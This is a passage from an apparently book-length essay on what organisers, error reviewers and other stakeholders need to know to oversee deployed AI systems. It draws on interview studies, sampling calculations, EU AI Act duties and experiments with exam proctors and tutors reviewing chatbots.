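To find out who needs to know what, researchers have to divide participants into roles. Some choose the roles before the first interview. The mismatch study divided its participants into data scientists, software engineers and operations staff. For *CritiqueCrew* (2026), a study of how product teams criticise designs, researchers interviewed three user-interface designers, three interaction designers, three product managers and three front-end engineers.

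Fixed roles make comparison easy and guarantee that each group on the list is represented, but they leave out anyone who isn't on it. A person with two jobs has to go into one column, and the roles may appear to have different needs in the final table mainly because each has its own column.

Hoffman and colleagues recruited people in a variety of roles, then revised the grouping based on the interview transcripts. People in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way, so the researchers grouped those roles into *role clusters*. Legal specialists and contracting professionals, for example, may need similar explanations. Nearly all the participants had worked in more than one role. Four described themselves as end-users although that was no longer their main job, so some of their remarks about users came from memory.

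Deriving roles from transcripts avoids forcing people into categories that don't fit them, but it can't identify a role if nobody who holds it was interviewed. The clusters also depend on the researchers' judgement, so another team might sort the same 18 transcripts differently. Like the grid of Suresh and colleagues, the clusters don't specify who should do which job.

Researchers can also derive roles by classifying what the AI does. *From Tool to Agent* compared cases and distinguished AI that assists workers, AI that makes consequential decisions the workers must explain, and AI that manages them. This classification showed, as job titles would not have, that workers could remain accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it had moved to the system.

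### Seventy-one people around large language models

In *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), Balayn, Corti and colleagues tried to cover many more roles than usual. Large language models (LLMs) generate text, and their supply chain is the teams and organisations that build, adapt, sell and use them. One company may adapt another's model and sell the result to a third. The adapting company's legal team then has to ask the model's developer how it collected its data, while the buyer's quality team needs to judge whether the finished system works well enough.

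The researchers interviewed 71 people from 10 private organisations, for 45 minutes on average. They recruited through their professional network, by snowballing and by convenience (taking whoever was easy to reach). The participants included engineering, user experience (UX), business and governance staff, and some end-users who were not AI experts. The listed roles include quality assessors, who are similar to error reviewers, but no data labellers.

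The interviewer first asked each person about their daily work and their concerns about harm from AI, and only then about explainability and transparency. This was a good decision because developers mentioned needing to know what rights they had to each customer's data when they discussed their work, not when the conversation turned to explainability. Balayn and colleagues therefore recommend that future studies ask about information needs without using the terms "explainability" and "transparency".

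The researchers coded the transcripts deductively for who needed what, then inductively for other themes. They don't report how many people did the coding or how well they agreed.

Interviewees most often needed to know the decisions behind an LLM's design (53%), followed by the system's rationale for an output (47%), basic explanations of LLMs (24%) and the model's limits (22%). Developers, algorithm researchers and quality assessors often asked for technical information to choose, debug or check a model. UX staff and product managers were more concerned with what to tell customers, end-users and ethics boards. End-users wanted to judge whether they could trust the company behind a product.

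These percentages can't be shares of all 71 participants. Four items in the table are at 2%, but one person out of 71 would round to 1% and two would round to 3%. Only a total of 45 or 55 people would produce every figure in the table, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

With either total, 2% is one person and 4% is two. This makes it possible to work out the size of some groups in the chart of needs by role, because its caption lists the needs that only one group mentioned:

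| Need | Group | Share of group | People who mentioned it | Size of group |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence in each output | Developers | 14% | 1 | 7 |
| Fairness measurements | Customer-centred roles | 9% | 1 | 11 |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | Customer-centred roles | 18% | 2 | 11 |
| Whether the model is open source | UX researchers | 25% | 1 | 4 |
| What other teams do | UX researchers | 50% | 2 | 4 |
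| Who created the model | End-users | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The 100% figure is based on one end-user. If the group had included a second end-user who didn't mention the model's creators, the figure would have been 50%.

The study's more convincing findings don't depend on percentages. The quality team needed to know about customers and end-users to test for social biases, but couldn't get this information from its place in the supply chain. Several deployers said they didn't know what harms an AI system might cause, and so couldn't ask about them. Many information needs known from earlier research never came up in the interviews, although all the participants were making decisions about these systems. Balayn and colleagues conclude that transparency rules can't rely solely on what people say they need, which seems right.

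### When people need to know it

A chart of needs by role has no place for time. Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, interviewed 30 employees of one large technology company in August and September 2019, well before the current generation of LLM products. All had worked on AI for analysing text and had explained such a system to someone else. Many of them shared their screens to show the slides and dashboards they had used. The researchers sorted the transcripts and notes into themes by similarity, and arranged the results by stage of the project:

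| Stage | Who asks | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Developers and researchers | Why it makes its predictions, and how to correct it |
| Demonstrating it to a client | Clients, their subject experts and lawyers | What data it learned from, whether it suits theirs, and whether it complies with the law |
| Using it | Clients and users | Why an output is not what they expected, and what they can do about it |

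For example, one service produced lists of leading medical experts, and clients wanted an explanation when a name they expected was missing. They could hardly have asked for this before seeing a list. Responsibility also shifts over time. One product manager described a client that at first had someone on its data-science team look after the model. In later projects with the same client, IT staff with little experience of AI did this job.

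Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 people who give explanations, 22 of whom were researchers or data scientists. They interviewed no clients or end-users because they had no access to them, and they acknowledge that the study gives only an indirect view of users' concerns.

The company also had reasons to keep explanations short. One data scientist talked about explaining a model's constraints without revealing too much about how it worked. A strategist said that if doctors had to learn AI for such systems to work, "we've lost the battle". He may be right about doctors, but his company sells these systems, so his opinion of what buyers need to know is not neutral evidence.

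Interviews with everyone around one system would be a useful comparison with these accounts, but no published study seems to cover an organiser, an error reviewer, a daily user, an engineer and a labeller of the same deployed system. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) reports nine interviews with seven employees working on a medical AI project called LungX. They included the chief technology officer, a developer, a product owner and a medical annotator, who was interviewed twice. The product owner also labelled medical data, so roles overlapped even in this small group.

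The electrocardiogram study covered a different part of the cycle. Its nine participants, all from the company Portal Telemedicina, were two executives, three developers and four technicians who carry out the examinations. Together the two studies roughly cover four of the five roles, but at different companies, so nobody can check one person's account against a colleague's.

### What a few interviews can miss

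Suppose a share *p* of the people in a role have a certain need, and each of them would mention it if asked. If a researcher interviews *n* people picked independently and at random, the probability that nobody mentions the need is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a need that 30% of rangers have, this probability is 0.7³, or 34%, with three interviews and 4% with nine.

| Share who have the need | 1 interview | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
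|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 66% | 48% | 39% | 31% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 24% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 6% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The columns for 1, 4, 7 and 11 interviews correspond to the groups in the LLM study.

Interviewing only a few people in each role can also make the roles look different when they aren't. If 30% of rangers and 30% of engineers have the same need, and a researcher interviews three of each, there is a 45% chance that the need turns up in only one of the two groups.

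*CritiqueCrew* interviewed three people in each of four roles. If 30% of the people in every role shared a need, there would be a nearly 99% chance of it coming up at least once in the 12 interviews, but only a 19% chance of it coming up in all four roles. The researchers stopped when new interviews no longer seemed to add themes, a point known as *saturation*, and used three further interviews as a check. Those three would still have a 73% chance of missing a need that one person in ten has.

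Researchers who do this work reasonably reply that they want to discover kinds of need, not measure how common each one is, and that one mention is enough for this. Only one end-user wanted to know who created the model, but the concern was real and a designer could reasonably look into it. But this reply doesn't justify printing percentages for groups of four, or concluding from a gap in a chart that a role lacks a need.

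The calculation is also too optimistic. It assumes that people mention every need they have. If only half of the people with a need mention it, the chance that nine interviews miss a need shared by 30% rises from 4% to 23%. The calculation also assumes independent random sampling, but snowball recruitment is not independent. Three rangers who recommend one another may have had the same training and have the same complaints. In the extreme case where they all think alike, three interviews reveal no more than one, and the chance of missing the need is 70% instead of 34%. A researcher can reduce this risk by deliberately looking for people unlike those already interviewed.

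AI interviewers may make larger samples affordable. For *SparkMe* (2026), researchers recruited 70 people through the freelance platform Upwork, ten from each of seven professions, and assigned each to one of two AI interviewers, with no human interviewer for comparison. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that, in two software-engineering studies, some interviews were incomplete and unusable and some departed from the protocol. It leaves open whether the rest were as rich as interviews by a person. A larger sample makes chance omissions less likely, but it still leaves out people whom recruitment never reaches.

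### Speaking for others

Much of what the literature says about users comes from people other than the users themselves. *Unlocking Fair Use in the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024), a literature review, summarises a 2022 study in which Hartikainen and colleagues looked at 12 companies. The technical team worked out what users needed in nine companies, and UX designers did so in the other three. Some participants said they often got this information from the client rather than from users.

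Interview studies can also rely on one group to describe another's needs. *Questioning the AI* (2020) interviewed 20 design and UX practitioners and developed a bank of questions that users typically ask about AI. Practitioners see many users and can describe patterns that one user couldn't. But *Information That Matters* (2024) later asked people affected by algorithmic decisions directly and found some different needs. The two studies concerned different systems, which may explain part of the difference.

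People seem to find it easier to discuss other people's needs than their own. Hoffman and colleagues were surprised that their participants talked about others' needs more often than their own, and 13 of the 18 made such remarks. Four also denied that some other group needed its own kind of explanation. If a developer says what users need, a researcher who files the remark under developers will record it as a developer's need, and one who files it under users will record a user need that no user stated.

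Managers are still worth interviewing. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) interviewed managers about the purpose and workings of an AI system, and separately interviewed the designers who used it. It treated the managers' accounts as background, which helped distinguish the designers' perceptions from technical facts. Keeping the two sets of interviews separate was better than mixing them, because a coordinator can explain why the charity bought the cameras but may not know that a ranger has stopped reading the alerts.

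The ranger might not tell a researcher either, if the coordinator arranged the interview. Recruiting through an employer gives researchers access to confidential systems, but the interviewees then share tools, training and rules about what they may say. Dhanorkar and colleagues recruited across departments to reduce this problem. This gave them a greater variety of projects, but the interviewees all still worked for the same company.

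Even a candid ranger can state only the needs she is aware of. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a method by Eiband and colleagues that addresses this by comparing how users think a system works with how experts say they should understand it. A researcher could ask the ranger how many animals the cameras miss. If she answers "hardly any", she needs to know about the 20 misses but would never have asked about them. But the method lets experts decide what she should understand, so they would have to know about the misses themselves.

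## What do organisers need to know?

The charity's coordinator can't see the 20 missed animals any more than the ranger can, but she can pay someone to look for them. She needs information not only for her own work but also to decide what work everyone else does. At least five decisions are hers:

| Decision | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Whether to use the system | What the charity would find without it, and how bad each kind of error is |
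| For which cases | How often it errs for each species and at each site |
| Who checks it | Who can recognise the animal, who is available, and who may call off a patrol |
| How much checking to pay for | How long a check takes, how many errors it finds and how many it adds |
| When to stop | Whether errors are increasing, what people complain about, and who may switch the system off |

Most of this information comes from other people. The engineer can measure error rates, and the ranger knows how bad a wasted drive is. But the coordinator has to judge for herself how bad it is to miss a rare animal, because nobody can look that up.

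### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A vendor could truthfully tell her that the system is 94.9% accurate, since it is right about 9,490 of the 10,000 pictures. But a system that never sent an alert would be 98% accurate, since it would be right about the 9,800 pictures without the animal.

Suppose she can also choose a stricter setting, which sends an alert only when the model is more confident:

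| | Current setting | Stricter setting | No alerts at all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Animals found | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Misses | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| False alarms | 490 | 98 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 98.2% | 98.0% |

The current setting finds the most animals but has the lowest accuracy, because accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight even though one is usually worse than the other.

If every alert leads to a drive and a miss is as bad as *r* wasted drives, the coordinator can measure both errors in wasted drives. The total is 490 + 20*r* for the current setting, 98 + 80*r* for the stricter one, and 200*r* with no alerts. The current setting is better than the stricter one if *r* is above about 6.5. If *r* is below about 0.8, she would do better with no alerts.

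She might think missing a rare animal is as bad as 50 wasted drives, which would make the current setting clearly best. If the counts were the same for a less threatened species, but a miss was only twice as bad as a wasted drive, the stricter setting would be best. So the best setting for the same model can differ between animals, even when its accuracy is the same.

### Paying for checks and knowing when to stop

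A reviewer who needs half a minute per picture could check all 670 alerts in about five and a half hours, and she might prevent 490 drives that would take 980 hours. But she will also make mistakes. If she wrongly dismisses 5% of the genuine alerts, the charity misses nine more animals. If each missed animal counts as 50 wasted drives, that is equivalent to 450 wasted drives, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. If she dismisses 10%, the checking does more harm than good. The coordinator therefore needs to know the reviewer's error rate as well as the system's.

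Checking the 9,330 pictures that raised no alert would take about 78 hours and find at most 20 animals. That may be worthwhile if a ranger can still reach them in time. Checking a random tenth of the pictures would take less than eight hours, but the sample would contain only two missed animals on average, with a 12% chance of containing none. A coordinator who heard that the reviewer had found nothing in such a sample could easily conclude, wrongly, that the remaining pictures contained no animals.

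Deciding when to stop using the system requires comparisons over time. If alerts fall from 670 to 400, the rangers will probably be pleased. The animals may have moved away, but the model may also be missing more of them, perhaps because of a dirty lens or a software update. Engineers call a gradual decline *drift* when it happens because the pictures no longer resemble those the model learned from. Complaints won't reveal the extra misses, so the organiser needs repeated samples taken in the same way, a limit agreed beforehand, and someone with the authority to act on it at night.

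### What organisers decide in practice

Researchers seem to have studied organisers less directly than engineers or users, judging by what they say about their own fields. Nobody appears to have counted the studies. Much of the evidence about organisers also comes from the people who build systems for them.

Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, found little empirical work on how organisations carry out oversight, so they collected examples of 20 AI systems in active use. This took more than 80 invitations over five months. They interviewed people who developed, deployed or maintained these systems, for about 45 minutes each, and drew a diagram of the workflow with them.

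In four of the 20 cases the system's output was final, and in another four it was final under certain conditions. A person had to approve the output in five cases and could use it as part of a larger piece of work in the other seven.

Some of the choices resemble the coordinator's. One insurer's system denies a simple claim by itself if the system's confidence in the denial is above a threshold the insurer has set. A claims analyst decides the rest. Unlike with the cameras, much of the harm from a wrong denial falls on the claimant. Claimants can appeal, but only after the denial, and the insurer learns nothing from those who don't. At a lender, factors such as the size of the loan determine how many credit officers must review an application, presumably because mistakes on large loans cost more.

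Most interviewees could name a regulation or industry standard they followed, but not any guidelines on good practice in AI governance. Control lay mainly with the chief technology officer in some organisations and with the chief risk officer in others. Many organisations had bought their systems from outside and could see little of how they worked, which can make a failure hard to trace or correct. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their collection can't show whether any of these arrangements is effective.

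The chatbot diary study mentioned in the previous section gives a closer view of one company. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, start from the premise that organisations leave human authority underspecified. Existing frameworks tell them to involve people, but rarely who may override an output or on what evidence. The two engineers who kept the diaries had built the chatbot. Each checked the other's account, and they compared both with project records. The researchers put 13 open questions to each expert, all of whom had at least three years' experience. They coded everything and merged the codes over five rounds into four themes. What each theme implies for an organiser is an inference, because the researchers have left practical guidance for later work:

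- *AI governance and human authority.* Who decided depended on expertise, the task and confidence in the output, and often went beyond people's formal roles. An organiser can't rely on job descriptions to find out who really makes a decision.
- *Human-in-the-loop iterative refinement.* Teams revised designs when expert judgement conflicted with the automated scores. An organiser who sees only the latest score won't know about the conflict.
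- *AI system lifecycle and operational constraints.* Limited staff, computing budgets and deadlines led teams to reduce the scope of projects and postpone improvements, so an organiser should ask what they left out.
- *Human-AI team collaboration and coordination.* People in different roles negotiated how to evaluate the system. The organiser needs to know what a score measures and who agreed to it.

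The chatbot's first version took its answers from the company's manuals, which often differed from what support staff actually did to solve problems. The team rebuilt it around knowledge written by people and gave support staff a web page where they could update topics and record questions the chatbot had failed to resolve. A manager who knew only the manuals would have had no reason to expect the first version to fail.

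Human evaluation took so much time that teams used it selectively, which is again a problem for the coordinator. Suksakul and colleagues say little about how managers handled this, though. Engineers wrote the diaries, the interviewees included data scientists and product managers, and the themes are broad enough to fit most software projects. The finding that authority shifted informally is plausible, but they give few details of who overruled whom.

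### Commissioning disturbing work

Labelling needs an organiser too. Companies and universities often hire *crowdworkers*, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, to label hate speech or violent material. Crowdworkers may also do *red teaming*, trying to make an AI system behave harmfully so that engineers can fix it. The people who write and post these tasks decide what the workers will see and what to tell them beforehand.

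In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) call organisers "task designers" and note that earlier research concentrated on workers and platforms. They interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, all but one in the United States. Twenty-one had commissioned labelling, and nine had commissioned the kind of prompting used in red teaming. Seventeen mentioned hate speech, the most common type of sensitive content. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, each person described one such task, from its purpose to what happened after workers finished it. The researchers coded the transcripts thematically.

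The task designers generally knew that the material could distress people, but they had to guess how much, without shared standards or direct advice from workers. One assumed that crowdworkers were used to such content from the internet. Another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on a limit. A third considered whether enough of the content was negative to justify a warning.

Their disclosures varied just as much. Some gave explicit warnings that named hate speech or said the task might cause fear and depression. Others mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was, or only added keywords such as "toxicity". One thought an honest description of the task was enough and didn't regard it as a warning. Several let workers leave partway through. One of them promised that leaving would not count against the worker, but those who left lost their pay.

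Some task designers learned about harm only afterwards. One was surprised when a worker reported that the content had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. Others inferred distress from short, vague answers, and one had stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers would exaggerate. On one platform, workers who left early never reached the feedback form at the end, so those who found the material unbearable were probably the least likely to report it. Another task designer avoided this problem by adapting a survey tool to show a form when someone tried to leave.

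Organisations rarely enforced disclosure to workers. One company had a department that reviewed every task before release, but this seemed to be an exception. Another had guidelines, but the task designer there said "there would be no consequences" for failing to inform workers. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their research from the stricter rules on human subjects.

Concern about data quality also discouraged disclosure. More task designers thought disclosure could harm the data than thought it would help. They feared that warnings would influence workers' answers, or deter some kinds of worker and leave an unrepresentative group. One designer, however, had received more short and vague answers after failing to warn workers adequately. Qian and colleagues say that designers don't have to choose between disclosure and good data. Their interviews can't establish this,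 because they recorded designers' beliefs about data quality and didn't measure it. An experiment could test the claim by randomly giving workers either a general or a specific warning, then comparing who stays and how well they label.

The study probably gives an overly favourable picture, since people who care about the subject may have been more willing to take part and to remember their good intentions. It also includes few people from large commercial labelling operations and no accounts from labellers themselves.

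### Provider, deployer and affected person

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this information by law. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a bank buys software to assess loan applicants, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the applicant is an affected person. A bank that builds its own software is both provider and deployer. The deployer is usually an organisation, so in practice an organiser is the employee who must make sure the organisation meets its duties.

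The duties below concern *high-risk* systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The charity's cameras would probably not be high-risk.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13*, updated to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must give the system's performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the measures for human oversight, the maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.

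This would help an organiser decide whether to use a system and for which cases. It can't show her how common the relevant cases are where she works, and this matters a lot, as the camera example shows. The list explicitly includes the computing resources a system needs but not the hours of human checking, although a provider could include those under oversight.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider can build in measures for this or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The article also covers *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. An overseer who is aware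 of the tendency may still have only half a minute to review each case. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing this bias as asymmetric.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't specify how many overseers are needed or how much time they should have per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. One adviser, writing in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, repeatedly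 met deployers who thought such duties belonged to the vendor. This is one person's experience, but it fits what Jorgensen and colleagues found about systems bought from outside.

Deployers must also inform the people their systems affect. An employer must tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace, and a bank must tell applicants if it uses one to help decide on their applications. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, people can also request an explanation of the main elements of a decision that seriously harmed them and the system's part in it. The organiser therefore needs records of individual decisions as well as overall error rates. For example, a bank that deletes its logs after six months may struggle to explain an older refusal.

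Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices. Providers and deployers must already support *AI literacy* by taking measures to help their staff, and others who operate AI systems for them, learn enough about AI.

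## What do error reviewers need to know?

An organiser can appoint an error reviewer and give her the authority to stop a system. To use that authority well, the reviewer needs information for four different tasks:

| Task | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Detect an error | What the right output would have been, with evidence that doesn't come from the system |
| Judge how serious it is | Who will act on the output, what harm the mistake could do, and whether it keeps happening |
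| Report or correct it | What she may change herself, and who deals with the rest |
| Learn what followed | Whether anyone acted on her report, and whether the error has stopped |

To check an alert, the charity's reviewer needs the full image, preferably with the images taken just before and after it, and a guide to animals that look like the rare one. The model's confidence score can't replace this evidence, because a model can give a wrong answer a high score. The reviewer also needs to know whether a ranger is about to set off, so she can judge how much a false alarm would matter.

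To report a recurring error, the charity's reviewer needs to know who can act on it. In the hospital example that Gaube and colleagues use, a governance committee limits the system to certain patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it gets wrong. Gaube and colleagues also say that feedback on past outcomes helps overseers interpret what they see. If the reviewer dismisses an alert and a ranger later finds the animal's tracks beside the camera, she learns something about her own judgement that she couldn't have learned from the picture.

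A careless report form can mislead engineers. In *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Ortmann Lee (2026) gives an example from Duolingo's online English exam, whose security she works on. When software detected headphones, reviewers decided only whether to flag the session. If the candidate was wearing a hearing aid, a fair reviewer answered no. An engineer who took that answer as feedback on the detector would count a correct detection as a mistake. Ortmann Lee recommends asking reviewers separately whether the detection was correct and whether it amounts to a violation.

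The charity could run into the same problem. Suppose an alert shows the rare animal, but it is an old female whose collar the rangers already track. The reviewer should be able to cancel the patrol without recording that the picture contains no animal.

### Checking 82 exam answers in 20 minutes

New reviewers may not know which of these tasks is theirs. The workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* had 12 participants with grading experience, six from computer science and six from psychology. They met in four groups of three, for two sessions of two hours. Each person received 82 answers to test questions, the points an AI model had given each answer, and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

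Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient and preferred to check only some answers, but they disagreed about which ones. Some chose answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others looked for students who might have failed because of a grading error, or for answers that were quick or fun to check. Reviewers find different errors depending on which answers they check. For example, a reviewer who looks only at students close to failing will not notice undeserved points at the top of the class.

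In the rest of the workshop the groups discussed what they had needed and designed a better interface on paper. The researchers coded the recordings and found four themes:

- *Understanding of the role.* Participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for. Two groups deliberately left out a button for accepting or rejecting each grade, because they did not want to slip back into grading everything.
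- *Understanding of the AI.* They asked for its confidence, its accuracy, its grading policy and the parts of an answer that had decided the grade. One participant thought it would have been easier to act as an overseer with more information about the system.
- *Meaningfulness.* They wanted to add something the AI could not, such as protecting a student from an unfair fail or writing an encouraging comment.
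- *Relations with others.* They wanted to discuss strange answers with other reviewers and to have some contact with the students. Some also wanted to talk to the AI as if it were a colleague.

The researchers combined these themes with a psychological model of good work to produce 12 points for designers to consider, including variety, feedback and a manageable workload. They warn that a human-like AI might satisfy a reviewer's wish for company but also bias her.

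The workshops are good evidence of how people react when they take over a checking job with little guidance. They are weaker evidence of what would help, because the researchers didn't measure how many errors anyone caught and nobody tried out the paper designs. The participants had also hardly used AI for grading before. They asked for confidence scores, which shows that they expected the scores to help, but the scores might not.

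### Three months of reviewing chats

Faas and colleagues then ran a much longer study of reviewers at work, following the eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students discussed exercises with an AI learning assistant. Besides their usual teaching and grading, each tutor read anonymised conversations and gave written feedback on at least five a week. This was asynchronous review in Baum and Laux's sense. If each tutor met the quota for 12 weeks, they covered about 480 conversations. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so most went unread.

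One researcher sat in on 12 weekly meetings. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended two one-hour workshops, after six and 12 weeks. At the first workshop they complained mainly that the work was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether it had any effect. The researchers responded with six changes, which they introduced in week nine:

| Change | What it offered the tutors | What happened |
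|---|---|---|
| Conversation Filter | Choosing chats by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control, and the work became more interesting |
| Peer Sharing | Posting a chat with a comment for the other tutors | Tutors gained a sense of community |
| Feedback Inbox | Comments on their own feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted it more often |
| Save-For-Later | Setting a chat aside | Few discussed it, though one tutor used it to collect chats to talk over with colleagues |
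| Student Messaging | Writing to a student, who could not reply | It created little connection, but some tutors used it to intervene more directly |
| AI Behaviour Change | Revised instructions for the assistant, based on their feedback | Tutors welcomed it, but it happened only once |

After the changes, seven tutors gave higher ratings for *mastery*, which covers clear goals and feedback on one's performance, and the eighth gave the same rating. But seven of the eight rated the task the same or worse for connecting with other people. Faas and colleagues suggest that Peer Sharing may have made the tutors notice what was still missing. With eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks of use, the ratings can't show which change had which effect.

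The interface was only part of the reason the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students, so the researchers used it to change the assistant only once. They summarised the recurring complaints and told the assistant to explain less of the context and give hints that revealed less. At least one tutor noticed the difference, but a tutor who had commented on a chat in week three still could not find out what had happened to that comment.

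The tutors also had no agreed standard for a good answer from the assistant. One tutor realised they had seen a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone responsible for the system has to decide how it should behave. This seems right, so organisers should give reviewers a standard for judging answers.

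*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) offers some similar evidence from automated checking. It examined 110 defective instances in tests of AI models that look for faults in code. In 20 readings, the models never flagged 57 of them. In two other ratings, AI models attributed most of the 57 to written specifications that left the right answer open. These ratings are shaky, since one of the models gave the same rating on only seven of 11 repeated items. Still, people and models plausibly both struggle to find departures from a standard that nobody has written down.

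With the most popular change, tutors who choose long or interesting chats can no longer tell how often the assistant makes mistakes in general. If most of its mistakes are in short, dull chats, tutors may miss nearly all of them. One compromise would be to let tutors choose three of their five weekly chats and to pick the other two at random.

Several tutors also said they enjoyed learning from the assistant. Faas and colleagues warn that a tutor who learns how to explain statistics from the assistant may become worse at noticing flaws in its explanations. The study doesn't show whether this happened, because it recorded how the work felt to the tutors and not how many errors they found.

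### Asking reviewers for independent evidence

A larger experiment did measure errors. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) studied the *proctors* who review alerts on Duolingo's exam. Software raises an alert when a candidate's typing suggests that she is copying a text rather than composing it. A proctor then watches the recording and decides whether to uphold the alert. The paper estimates that the software flags about 1% of candidates who are not copying.

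An experiment tested whether proctors would catch false alerts. Fake alerts were added to 170 randomly selected sessions in which the software had raised no alert and earlier proctors had found no misconduct. Proctors then reviewed these sessions as part of their normal work, without being told about the test. The candidates had already received their certified scores, so the experiment couldn't affect them. In early 2025, proctors rejected only half of the fake alerts. According to Ortmann Lee, the proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's own accuracy measures, so their good overall scores had hidden this weakness.

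In March 2025, the company changed the guidelines. Odd typing no longer counted as grounds for upholding an alert, presumably because it was what the software had already reported. The new version listed the presence of an outside source as a sign of copying, and told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. The researchers repeated the experiment in July with 170 different sessions. They also looked at how proctors had treated genuine alerts, meaning those that the software had really raised:

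| | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fake alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |

The researchers compared different sessions about five months apart, rather than randomly assigning proctors to the old or new guidelines. They acknowledge that something else may have changed in the meantime. The improvement on fake alerts is large enough to make the new guidelines look worthwhile, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it the guidelines caused.

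The proctors in the second row may have become better at recognising bad alerts, or just more suspicious of all alerts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other systems' recommendations, uses two standard measures to separate these possibilities. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed outputs from sound ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. If every genuine alert was correct, the proctors' sensitivity rose from 1.34 to 1.68, where zero would mean they couldn't tell bad alerts from good ones. Their criterion fell from 0.67 to 0.29, so they also became more willing to reject alerts in general.

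But some genuine alerts were probably wrong, and nobody knows how many. Suppose 18% were, and the proctors rejected those at the same rate as the fakes and never rejected a correct one. They would then have rejected 9% of all genuine alerts under the old guidelines (50% of the 18%) and 13% under the new ones (71% of the 18%). These match the reported figures, so the extra rejections may have done no harm. But if all the genuine alerts were correct, every extra rejection let a cheat through. Belzak and colleagues say that simulated or confirmed cases of cheating would help to settle which is true.

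An average can also hide differences between the people under review. With the original guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts about American, Canadian and French candidates, 40% of those about Indian candidates and only 18% of those about Chinese candidates. Later they rejected 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had only 15 to 30 candidates, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap under the original guidelines is too large to ignore. A proctor who sees one case at a time can't detect such a pattern in her own decisions, so somebody would have to show it to her.

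### Looking where the system found nothing

Fake alerts test whether reviewers recognise a false alarm, but can't test whether anyone would notice a miss. To find any of the charity's 20 missed animals, the reviewer has to sample the 9,330 pictures that raised no alert.

Suppose she picks 500 of these pictures at random, which at half a minute each takes just over four hours. To work out the chance that she sees none of the 20, take the missed animals one at a time. The first is outside her sample with probability 8,830/9,330. If it is, the second is outside with probability 8,829/9,329, and so on:

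(8,830/9,330) × (8,829/9,329) × … × (8,811/9,311) ≈ 0.33

So a third of the time she will find nothing, although the system misses one animal in ten. If she does find a miss, she can estimate the total by counting each one about 19 times, since she looked at roughly one picture in 19:

| Misses in her sample | Chance of this | Estimated misses in all 9,330 | Estimated share of animals caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
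| 0 | 33% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 19 | 91% |
| 2 | 20% | 37 | 83% |
| 3 or more | 9% | 56 or more | 76% or less |

After an empty sample, the reviewer should report an upper limit on the number of misses, not just "no misses found". If there had been 55 misses, a sample of 500 would have been empty less than 5% of the time. So she can say with 95% confidence that there are at most 54, which would mean the system catches at least 77% of the animals. One empty sample cannot establish a tighter limit at that confidence.

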